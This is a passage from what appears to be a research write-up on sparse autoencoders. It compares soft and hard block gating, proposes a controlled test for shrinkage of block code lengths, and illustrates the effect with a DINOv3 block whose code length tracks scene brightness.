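If Fel and colleagues used the soft gate, their experiments compare soft with hard gating, but the Group Lasso BSF also has an extra penalty and a variable number of active blocks. They matched the average number of active blocks between designs, but this doesn't make the codes equally informative, because a soft gate can keep a block active while shrinking its length almost to zero.

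A clean test would compare two autoencoders that differ only in whether the gate shortens the blocks it keeps, with the same encoder, decoder limits, loss and average number of active blocks. It should also measure the scale factor that best fits the reconstructions to the inputs. This measurement revealed shrinkage in ℓ1 autoencoders, but none of these studies reports it for blocks.

The test would be most informative for features whose strength varies, since an encoder can compensate for shrinkage when all codes have the same length. Fel and colleagues found a candidate in DINOv3. When they rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun, the length of one block's code followed the brightness of the scene. With a threshold of 1, a soft gate would turn pre-activations of length 2 and 4 into codes of length 1 and 3, changing their ratio from 2 to 3.
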